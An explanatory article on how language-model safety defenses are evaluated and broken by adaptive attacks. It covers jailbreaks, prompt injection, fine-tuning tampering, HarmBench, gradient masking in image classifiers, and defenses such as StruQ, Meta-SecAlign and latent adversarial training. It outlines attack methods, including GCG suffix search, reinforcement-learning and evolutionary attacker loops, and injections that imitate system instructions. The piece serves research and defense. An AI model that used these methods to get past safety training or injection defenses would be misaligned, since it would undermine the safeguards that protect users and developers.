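# Adaptive attacks on language-model safety training: what happened when defenses were tested again

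## What is an adaptive attack, and what counts as generalization?

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Companies that turn these models into assistants train them further to decline some requests, such as those for help with malware or chemical weapons. Users keep finding ways around this safety training, and researchers keep publishing methods to strengthen it. The researchers usually test a method by running known attacks against the protected model, and they report how many succeed.

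An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defense it has to beat. A defense that stops known attacks can still fail against adaptive ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-attacked twelve published defenses and reached success rates above 90% against most of them. The original evaluations of most of these defenses had reported near-zero attack success.

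### Refusal training and the ways around it

Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Either the examples pair harmful requests with refusals, or raters mark the refusal as the better of two answers. The training makes refusals to such requests more likely. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, call the result a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. The model usually retains the ability to answer, which an attacker can try to recover.

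A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its training should make it refuse. Users may write one by hand, often as a role-play, or use a program to search for one.

In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file that the model reads while working on the user's task. This is possible because, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) explains, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Refusal training may not cover the injected instruction, because an action such as forwarding a document can be legitimate in one setting and theft in another. NIST also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for cases where the user overrides the instructions of an application's developer, while Nasr and colleagues reserve "prompt injection" for attacks on the user.

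*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as modifying a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or its latent representations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer). Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can be enough to suppress refusals, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them by accident. The threat is most serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, yet developers seldom report testing for it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found published results of pre-release adversarial fine-tuning for only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

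### Four families of defense

Adversarial training produces attacks during training and teaches the model to refuse them. The version in *HarmBench* keeps a pool of attack strings, uses an optimizer to improve them against the current model, and trains the model to refuse the improved strings.

Representation-based defenses change the model's internal activations to disrupt its processing of harmful content before it can produce a harmful answer. Circuit breakers are the best-known example.

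Reasoning-based defenses train a model to write out its reasoning about a request and the safety rules that bear on it before it answers.

Tamper-resistant defenses are meant to keep a model's refusals intact after later changes to its weights. One of them, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that the attacks do less damage.

The families overlap. For instance, latent adversarial training is adversarial training in which the simulated attacker disturbs the model's activations instead of its input text.

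All of these defenses can reduce the number of harmful answers by making the model refuse too much. A model that refuses every request gives no harmful answers, but it is useless. Tests of a defense therefore also need to measure over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests) and how well the model still does ordinary work.

### What the attacker can reach, and what the attacker knows

Whether a defense works depends on who is attacking, so a threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget in advance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is the standard guidance on this subject for image classifiers, and most of its vocabulary is now used for language models. It treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to disprove or trivially false.

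Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- White-box access. The attacker has the weights, can watch the internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change any value inside the model.
- Black-box access with output probabilities. The attacker can only send inputs, but gets back the scores the model gave to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). These reveal whether a change to the prompt has moved the model slightly closer to complying, even while it still refuses.
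- Black-box access with text only. The attacker sees the finished answer and nothing else.

A chat window can be even more restrictive. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), the attackers could not edit the model's earlier replies or dictate the opening of its next one, though some programming interfaces allow both. In a transfer attack, the attacker finds a prompt that works on another model and then tries it on the target, so developing the attack requires no access to the target.

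Most real attackers have text-only access, but researchers often test with white-box access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that white-box access permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement. A defense that resists a white-box attacker also resists a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold. This reasoning assumes the best possible attack at each level of access. The attacks researchers actually have can be much weaker, so a white-box attack may fail only because it is a poor attack. Nasr and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks on language models are still unreliable, and they generally recommend methods that search in ordinary text.

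An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their access to it. Security researchers conventionally assume that the attacker knows how the system works. This convention is named after the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published it in 1883. Carlini and colleagues apply it even to black-box threat models, because nobody can count on keeping an algorithm secret. A defender may still keep a small piece of information secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn for each input would meet both conditions.

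It is more useful to distinguish adaptive attacks from white-box attacks, although NIST counts adaptive attacks as a type of white-box attack. Someone who has read the paper on a defense and then attacks it through a chat window is an adaptive attacker with text-only access.

Researchers disagree more about the last element, the attacker's budget, than about the others. Nasr and colleagues give their attacker a lot of computation to test whether a defense works at all. They accept that real security often depends on how much computation an attack requires, but they think a defense provides little security if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours.

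### Fixed prompts, generic algorithms and fitted attacks

The simplest test sends the defended model a list of prompts that worked on earlier models, without changing them in response to the defense. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a paper on a defense that rewrites the user's prompt before the model receives it, acknowledges that its experiments use fixed attack instances and so directly test the defense only against an attacker who is unaware of it. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues saw "no justification" for studying such an attacker and called success against one a bare minimum. That seems a little harsh for language models, since many people do paste in old jailbreaks they found online, but an attacker who does this is still a weak opponent.

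A second kind of test runs a generic attack algorithm, unchanged, against the defended model. The most common one in this literature is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a white-box method from 2023 that searches for a short string of tokens to append to a harmful request. It uses a token-forcing objective, which maximizes the probability that the answer begins with a chosen opening that signals compliance, in the hope that the rest of the answer will comply too. At each step, the algorithm uses gradients to propose replacements for tokens in the string and tests them. Nasr and colleagues count 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a string of only 20 tokens. Other generic algorithms use a second language model as the attacker, which writes a prompt and revises it based on the reply.

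Testing with these algorithms counts as static evaluation because, although they react to the model they are attacking, they use a fixed objective, settings and budget that somebody chose for other models. The literature does not use the word "adaptive" consistently. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) applies it to an attacking model that reads replies and revises its prompts. Carlini and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires working out why the defense might stop existing attacks, then customizing them or designing new ones. The stricter definition is the one that matters for the disputes over these defenses. Under it, an attacker that revises its prompts is adaptive only once somebody has fitted it to the defense.

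*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) shows that adapting an attack to a defense can take only a small change. The defenses it attacks are detectors that flag suspicious prompts. Standard GCG optimizes only for a compliant opening in the model's response, so it may produce strings that a detector catches. The adapted version adds a weighted penalty for detection to the loss that GCG minimizes, and the rest of the algorithm can stay the same. Adapting to other defenses might mean changing the objective, searching for longer, or having a person craft the attack instead of a program.

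Some recent papers run both static and adaptive tests. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that its defense stopped 94% of a static suite of instruction injections, but adds that a low static attack rate "shows little" until an independent attacker adapts. It then uses a different language model to attack the defense and reports the highest attack rate across four families of attack.

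### Counting successes

Researchers usually report the result of these tests as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains the harmful result. A judge, either a person or a program, decides whether an answer counts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is slightly misleading, because the figure is usually the share of goals met rather than the share of attempts that worked.

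Write s(a, i) = 1 if attack a breaks request i, and 0 if it does not. With n requests, three different rates follow:

- For one attack: ASR(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ s(a, i).
- For an ensemble E of attacks: ASR(E) = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₐ s(a, i), where a runs over the attacks in E. A request counts as broken if any attack in the set breaks it.
- For a threat model T: the same formula, with a running over every attack that T allows, including those nobody has thought of yet. This is the rate for the strongest possible attacker, who picks the best method for each request.

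Li and colleagues apply the second formula to six automated attacks and 240 requests. They call the result an upper bound on automated attacks, which is correct for those six, but it is a lower bound on the third rate.

An invented case makes the differences visible. Suppose a defended model faces ten harmful requests, numbered 1 to 10.

| Attack | Requests broken | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of old jailbreaks | 3 | 10% |
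| Generic string search | 3, 7 | 20% |
| Generic attacker model | 5, 9 | 20% |
| Ensemble of the three above | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 40% |
| Attack fitted to the defense | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 80% |
| All four attacks together | 1 to 9 | 90% |

Before anyone writes the fitted attack, a paper on this defense could truthfully report three figures from the same runs: an average ASR of 17%, 20% for the strongest single attack, or 40% for the ensemble. The ensemble rate is higher because the attacks fail on different requests, and an attacker who has all three would try another when one fails. The fitted attack misses request 7, which the plain string search had already broken, so the best available estimate for the threat model is 90%, though the true figure could be 100%.

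Carlini and colleagues recommend the ensemble method of counting, which takes the best attack separately for each example. Hossain and colleagues instead report the score of the single most damaging attack and the average over malicious attacks. Their scores also measure how specific and convincing the answers are, so they are not strictly attack success rates (ASRs). An ASR also depends on the number of tries and on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the same attack at 96.0% under one judge and 2.7% under another.

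### HarmBench

Many of the disputed results come from one test set, HarmBench. Mazeika and colleagues built it in 2024 because earlier papers had each used their own requests and their own judge, so their results could not be compared. It contains 510 harmful "behaviours", which are descriptions of things a model should not do. Of these, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of context and 110 come with an image. The topics include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and misinformation. Mazeika and colleagues based the behaviours on the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and tried to leave out requests that many people would have innocent reasons to make.

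HarmBench includes contextual requests to make the harm less trivial. One author took 20 of these and 20 requests from AdvBench, an older and widely used set, and spent ten minutes on each with a search engine. The searches found answers to half of the AdvBench requests and none of the contextual ones.

For everything except copyright, the judge is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B Chat, a small open model from Meta. HarmBench trained it to imitate GPT-4's verdicts. Each of 15 rounds collected answers on which the two disagreed and retrained the small model on all the answers collected so far. On a set of human-labelled answers, it agreed with the labels 93.2% of the time. The judge counts an answer as a success if the attacked model clearly tries to do the harmful thing, even badly, so malware that does not run still counts. A HarmBench ASR therefore measures willingness separately from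 skill and is not a direct measure of danger. The standard for copyright is stricter. A program compares fingerprints of the answer with fingerprints of the protected text and counts only a close match.

HarmBench reserves 410 behaviours for the final test, and developers may not tune attacks or defenses on them. It also supplies a separate judge for use during development, so that nobody optimizes against the judge used for the final score. In the first large comparison, which covered 18 attack methods and 33 models, no attack worked on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one. Those models are long obsolete, but the requests were still in use in 2025, when Nasr and colleagues took their jailbreak tests from HarmBench.

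Mazeika and colleagues left filters and other additions around the model out of their main comparison. They reasoned that testing such defenses properly requires adaptive attacks written for each one. They thought defenses trained into the model itself could be assessed more easily with an existing set of attacks. That judgment was later tested when Nasr and colleagues re-attacked twelve defenses, including circuit breakers and others trained into the model.

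### Two claims under one word

Papers on defenses often report that a method generalizes. This sometimes means that the model behaves well on average on new inputs, such as harmful requests on topics or in wordings absent from its training, and sometimes that it resists inputs someone has searched for to make it fail. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) calls the first property distributional robustness and the second adversarial robustness.

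Let h(x) = 1 if the model gives a harmful answer to input x, and 0 otherwise. The average-case failure rate is the mean of h(x) over inputs drawn from some distribution. The worst-case failure rate is the fraction of harmful requests q for which h(x) = 1 for at least one input x that an attacker could use to pursue q under the threat model. A few hundred samples give a decent estimate of the average-case rate, but nobody can compute the worst-case rate for a real language model because there are too many possible inputs to check.

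A model can do very well on random inputs and still fail completely against an attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs, so a tester who tries a million of them has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An attacker does not sample at random and needs to find only one failure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes the same distinction for safety research in general, and compares it with nuclear regulation, where a good expected outcome is not enough to show that a plant is safe.

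One reason to expect the gap in language models is "mismatched generalization". NIST describes a class of jailbreaks that exploit it with inputs outside the model's safety training but within its abilities. For example, a model may understand text in a cipher or a less common language but have little or no training in refusing harmful requests written that way. Measurements on current models fit this explanation. *aiXamine* (2026) compared each model's best and worst categories within the same test and found an average gap of 47 percentage points for resistance to jailbreaks, against 13.6 for robustness to ordinary unfamiliar inputs. A random user would hardly notice this unevenness, but an attacker can target the worst category directly.

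A model can fit its safety training data well and still be vulnerable to attack. In an experiment in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), the version of a model that learned to refuse without any simulated attack fitted the training data fastest and best, but was substantially more vulnerable when the researchers disturbed its internal activations.

Defense papers most often make a claim that falls between these two, that a method holds against attacks it was not trained on. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026), on safety training for models that reason before they answer, reports an average ASR of 1.33% under adversarial attacks and takes this as support for robustness across different attack strategies. This is stronger evidence than a result on fresh requests alone, because at least some of the inputs come from a search. But an average over attacks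 doesn't show how often the strongest one succeeded. Existing attacks are also only a sample of what people devised against earlier models, so good results on them are average-case evidence and don't show how the method would hold against an adaptive attacker, who designs an attack around the defense.

One working attack within the stated threat model therefore refutes a worst-case claim, while a failed attack supports it only to the extent that the attacker was competent and tried hard. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside that threat model may reveal something useful about a defense's limits but does not break the defense. For example, fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals does not refute a claim that it resists prompt-based attacks.

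## What did a decade of broken image defenses teach?

Researchers distrust near-zero attack success rates because many such results failed to hold up in earlier work on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) shows a well-known case, in which a small calculated change to a photo of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon with high confidence.

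The attacker has to stay within an agreed limit. A common one is that no pixel may change by more than 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which raises the classifier's loss L, a number that is high when the answer is wrong, in small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the classifier's weights and α the step size. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which the loss rises, and Π pulls the result back inside the limit. Papers in this field usually report accuracy under attack, the share of pictures the classifier still labels correctly, so a successful attack means low accuracy. Most tests used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, tiny colour photos of ten kinds of object.

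### Ten detectors

Early attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly mostly failed, so researchers tried to detect and reject these examples instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers and defeated all of them. They began with a strong attack that was not designed to evade the detectors, and six of the ten did much worse than their developers had believed. They then designed attacks to fool the classifier and the detector at once. Against these, five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

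Some detectors relied on quirks of a particular dataset. One used a statistical difference between natural and adversarial MNIST digits, which Carlini and Wagner traced to the border pixels. These are almost always blank in natural digits, and ordinary attacks happened to alter them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

The defense that came closest to surviving switches off random parts of the network and flags pictures on which the answers vary. Carlini and Wagner's first adapted attack failed. The detector still caught 60% of adversarial examples, so the defense would have looked fairly good if they had stopped there. They traced the failure to a badly scaled objective, replaced it with one averaged over many random versions of the network, and reached 98% success. The changes to CIFAR-10 pictures had to be about five times larger than without the defense, but they were still invisible.

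### How gradient masking works

Many image defenses failed through gradient masking, in which the defense makes the attacker's search fail without removing the weakness. OpenAI explains it with a thought experiment:

1. A classifier reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" for a picture. A tiny change to the picture shifts these numbers slightly, so the attacker can see which changes make "cat" more likely and keep making them.
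2. The defender hides the probabilities and shows only the likeliest label. Tiny changes now have no visible effect, and the attacker has no gradient to follow.
3. A gradient-based test finds few adversarial examples, and the defense appears to work.
4. The classifier's decisions are the same as before, however. Every picture that it used to mistake for a cat, it still mistakes for a cat.
5. The attacker trains a substitute model to imitate the classifier's labels, finds adversarial examples with the substitute's gradients, and tries them on the original. Many of them work.

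The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which also demonstrated the last step. Examples built on a substitute model fooled a model trained to resist small perturbations up to 71.25% of the time. They stopped working against a model trained on perturbations twice as large, which had therefore gained some real resistance to them.

### Nine defenses, then thirteen

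Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no mathematical proof of it. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from a defense's design. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. There were three causes, each with its own remedy:

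- **Shattered gradients.** An operation such as rounding pixel values leaves the gradient missing or wrong. The attacker runs the real defense forwards, but substitutes a smooth approximation of that operation when computing the gradient.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The defense changes the picture or the network at random, so a gradient from a single run is misleading. The attacker averages over many runs.
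- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defense puts the picture through a long chain of computation, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the chain.

One defense randomly resized and padded each picture. Its developers had considered an attack that averaged over many random settings and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

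By 2020, nearly all new defense papers included some kind of adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-attacked thirteen recent defenses, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and got past every one with existing tools. The teams behind twelve of the thirteen defenses confirmed the results. The problem was now poor adaptive attacks rather than missing ones. Developers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without considering what kind of attack the new one required.

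The table gives examples from both studies, all on CIFAR-10 except random resizing, which used the larger ImageNet collection.

| Defense | Accuracy in the original attack | Accuracy in the new attack | Fault in the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (2018) | 50% | 0% | Searched badly over pixel values coded in discrete steps |
| Random resizing (2018) | 32.8% | 0% | Fitted only a few fixed random settings |
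| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training (2020) | 50% | 0.16% | Followed gradients that held only over minute distances |
| Ensemble diversity (2020) | 48% | 0% | Stopped after 10 steps |
| Error-correcting codes (2020) | 57% | under 5% | Lost the gradient to numerical instability |
| Mixup inference (2020) | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaged the results of failed attacks instead of the gradients at each step |
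| Asymmetrical adversarial training (2020) | 30% | 11% | Tried to fool every detector when only one mattered |

Some attacks needed only trivial repairs. Against ensemble diversity, tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Asymmetrical adversarial training was harder to break. Tramèr and colleagues had expected it to survive because its developers seemed to have done everything right. It kept some robustness against the new attack, but much less than the original paper reported.

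They also concluded that nobody can fully automate this work. AutoAttack, then the best automated suite, had covered four of the same defenses. It only partly succeeded against two that the hand-fitted attacks broke completely. For any given attack, somebody can build a weak defense that happens to stop it, so surviving a list of old attacks is only a sanity check.

### Warning signs of a failed test

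Gradient masking produces results that make no sense if the attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack beats a many-step attack. The longer search should do at least as well, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has more information. When developers combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training, their white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while examples transferred from another model cut it to 67%.
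- An unlimited attack does not reach 100% success. Without a limit, the attacker can replace the picture altogether.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient search finds none.
- A much larger limit on the perturbation does not raise the success rate.

The paper on error-correcting codes contained a version of the third sign. It reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by half its range, which is enough to turn any picture a uniform grey. The defense's developers took the accuracy curve that included this result as evidence that they had avoided gradient masking.

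The 2020 study adds other signs. If an adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defense, it is probably badly adapted, as happened with mixup inference. A large gap between two nearly equivalent attacks is also suspicious. In one paper, two versions of PGD whose success rates normally differ by a few percentage points succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues found that the developers' code had left out the sign operation in the formula above.

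These checks can expose a bad test, but passing them doesn't prove much. Another of the thirteen papers showed no clear warning signs, yet an attack designed for its detector reduced the detection rate from 71.4% to zero.

### Why attacks inside the training loop worked better

The two 2018 defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The stronger one came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who treated defense as a problem in robust optimization:

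min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, and E is the average over pictures x and their labels y. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that raises the current model's loss the most. In the outer minimization, the defender chooses weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low. If the loss is low for every δ in S, no attack within the limit can succeed, whether known or new.

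The training program runs PGD against the model's current weights, adjusts them so that the model labels the perturbed pictures correctly, and then attacks the new weights. Under the strongest attacks Mądry and colleagues tried, the resulting models kept 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 89.3% on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues could not refute these claims. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, but there is evidence that it does so well. When Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around the same picture, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers.

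Training on attacks computed in advance lacks this feedback. Two of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke were trained on adversarial examples generated once, against an undefended model. On MNIST, they caught about 98% of new examples made the same way. But the defended models had weaknesses that the training data didn't cover. When Carlini and Wagner attacked those models directly, they succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger than an undefended model required.

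Training a model against an attack does not help if the attack is weak. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied models trained against a one-step attack. Such a model can lower its training loss either by resisting perturbations or by distorting its loss near each training picture so that the attack perturbs the picture in the wrong direction. They found this distortion in large ImageNet models. A one-step attack using one such model's own gradients caused an error rate of 26.6%, while adversarial examples made using an undefended model caused 36.3%. They then added adversarial examples made using other, fixed models to the training data, because the model being trained could not affect the strength of those examples. This improved resistance to black-box attacks, but Mądry and colleagues point out that a white-box PGD attacker can still reliably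 beat such networks.

Even good adversarial training gives narrow protection. The MNIST model's accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the perturbation size used in training, and Athalye and colleagues note that training under one measure of distortion gives only limited robustness under others. The CIFAR-10 network also classified fewer unmodified pictures correctly after adversarial training (87.3%) than after ordinary training (95.2%). *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training is still robust in tests, but scales poorly with model size and does not carry over to other threat models. Some newer defenses come with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer, but that size is typically too small to cover all the changes people fail to notice.

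### What is different about language models

The min-max formula requires a set of allowed attacks, a loss that measures failure, and a reliable way to find the worst case. All three are harder to supply for language models than for image models.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no agreed limit on what an attacker may type into a language model. The limit on pixel changes in image research was artificial, but it let researchers compare defenses on equal terms. Researchers now also have to decide which outputs count as successful attacks. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage gets harmful text back, but has hardly exposed a weakness.

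The loss is also a problem, because recognizing harm takes more judgment than recognizing a wrong label. When the judge is a language model, an attack may fool both the judge and the target model. A defense that used the same judge as an internal filter would get a perfect score by construction.

Finding the worst case is harder for language models than for image classifiers because text is discrete. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1%, but there is no word 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog", so a gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement will help. White-box attackers can get around this by optimizing the numerical vectors that represent the words, as researchers later did against circuit breakers. Attacks that must produce real text, such as GCG, also need a lot of tuning.

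Rando and colleagues also report a more hopeful view, that defending against jailbreaks might be simpler than defending classifiers. A language model only has to avoid certain behaviour in all contexts, whereas a classifier must be able to give every label in the right context. This argument seems right for behaviour that is never acceptable, but many requests are harmful only in some settings.

The role of human attackers has also changed. Nasr and colleagues recall that gradient algorithms that needed little compute broke image defenses far more effectively than any person could by hand, so people contributed by writing the right code. Against language models, skilled people routinely beat the algorithms through trial and error. A failed automated attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD attack on a classifier.

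## Does training on known attacks protect against new ones?

Adversarial training made image classifiers more robust when a strong attack ran inside the training loop. Searching for attacks in text is much slower, and the first trained defenses against prompt injection did not search for attacks during training. Their developers trained on simple attacks written in advance and hoped the model would learn a rule general enough to cover cleverer ones.

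### StruQ

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Databases solved that problem by accepting commands and data separately. StruQ is meant to give language models the same separation.

A program in front of the model puts the trusted instruction and the untrusted data into two sections, divided by reserved marker tokens. It also deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an attacker cannot fake the end of the data section. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to follow only the instruction section. The training set starts from ordinary examples, each with an instruction, usually some data, and a good answer:

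- Half of the examples stay as they are.
- A quarter get a second instruction, borrowed from another example, at the end of the data.
- A quarter get a forged exchange at the end of the data: a fake answer to the first instruction, then a second instruction, set off by imitation markers.

The target answer always responds only to the original instruction. Training uses the usual fine-tuning loss, which raises the probability of that answer. The borrowed instructions are random and harmless, so making them requires no search. Chen and colleagues expected resistance to unseen attacks because the rule, to ignore any instruction in the data section, depends on where an instruction appears and not on how it is worded. A model that had fully learned this rule would be immune to every kind of injection.

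The StruQ paper tested its defense on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, small models that are now obsolete. Hand-written attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time without the defense and at most 2% of the time with it. The paper also tested near-copies of the defense's markers, which the filter would miss, and these attacks worked at most 1% of the time.

Two automated attacks did much better. TAP, in which a language model writes injections and revises them after seeing the results, succeeded on 9% of examples with the defended Llama and 36% with the defended Mistral. GCG, the white-box string search, reached 58% with Llama and 56% with Mistral. The original paper therefore contained evidence that the rule had not fully carried over to new attacks. Chen and colleagues suggested this was because these attacks fit each injection to the user's task, which the training examples never did.

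### Meta-SecAlign

The same group's next defense, *SecAlign* (2024), kept the two sections but trained the model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. The group claimed "strong security to unseen attacks". *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) then adapted the defense for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks.

Each training example has an input x that contains an injection, an answer y⁺ that does what the user asked, and an answer y⁻ that does what the injection asked. Training minimizes a loss called DPO (direct preference optimization):

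−log σ( β · log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original model, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more likely than it was in the original model and y⁻ becomes less likely. The comparison with π₀ keeps the new model from changing so much that it loses its general abilities.

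Chen and colleagues found that SecAlign made agents much less useful because its training injections always came at the end of the data. The model had fit these attacks by learning to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's, instead of learning the intended rule. Meta-SecAlign puts 45% of injections at the start of the data and 45% at the end, and uses forged exchanges for the rest. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks such as booking travel and managing files, this raised the share of tasks completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. Meta-SecAlign also takes both answers from the original model, so that training does not teach it another model's style.

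Meta-SecAlign, applied to Llama 3.3 70B, cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack from 14.7% to 1.9%. On SEP, a large test of whether models follow instructions planted in data, the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 4.0%. The protection generalized to agent tasks, which were not in the training data, but less well to a new kind of attack, GCG, which still succeeded 47.1% of the time.

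### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a defense against jailbreaks that disturbs a model's activations during training. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) start from evidence that fine-tuning suppresses harmful abilities without removing them, which would make a jailbreak one of many ways to bring a suppressed ability back. They hoped that training against disturbances of a model's internal features would cover many different prompts at once, because those features are more abstract than words.

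For a harmful request x, with a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ, training alternates between two steps:

1. The attacker looks for a small disturbance δ of the activations that minimizes L(x, δ, ỹ), the loss on the harmful answer. This makes the harmful answer likely. The search uses PGD, the standard attack on image classifiers, at four layers of the network.
2. The defender adjusts the weights to minimize L(x, δ, y), so that the model refuses in spite of the disturbance.

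LAT therefore does optimize its attacks inside the training loop, unlike StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. In the main experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues combined it with a similar attack on the vectors that represent the input words. The results for Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, were:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker model that revises its prompts (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
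| Attacker writes the opening of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

On Llama 2, LAT matched or beat HarmBench's adversarial training, which searches for real strings, on all but one measure, and it used over 700 times fewer passes through the model. But optimizing attacks during training only protects against the kinds of attack the optimization can represent, and small disturbances at four layers may not cover everything a prompt can do. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand.

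### Twelve defenses attacked again

Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ and Meta-SecAlign again in October 2025, along with ten other defenses. LAT was not among them. The team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, and included Chawin Sitawarin, who had helped to develop StruQ. They did not set out to invent a new kind of attack. They describe existing ones as versions of a single loop:

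1. **Propose** some candidate prompts.
2. **Score** each one by how close it brings the defended system to the attacker's goal.
3. **Select** the most promising.
4. **Update** whatever produces the candidates, and repeat.

They ran four versions of it.

The gradient version was GCG, which they used against only one defense.

In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacker model without safety training generates a prompt, receives the reply and a score, and tries again, over five rounds. It gets 32 sessions per example, or 160 attempts, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely. The attacker also receives the methods section of the paper describing the defense. For the trained defenses, the score depends on how probable the target words are, so the attack requires access to output probabilities as well as text.

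The search version is an evolutionary algorithm. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a sample of earlier attempts and writes eight new variants. A second model grades the results from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied pool of the best. The algorithm makes up to 800 queries per scenario and needs only the system's visible outputs and, if there is a detector, its confidence score.

The human version was a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's actions as it worked through a task containing their injection.

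All three trained defenses failed. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's activations on harmful content. It also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, where the goal, as in the original paper, was to make the model print a chosen phrase. The attacker could add text before the data. Most of the successful injections against StruQ imitated system-level instructions, which StruQ's filter cannot remove because it deletes only StruQ's own markers.

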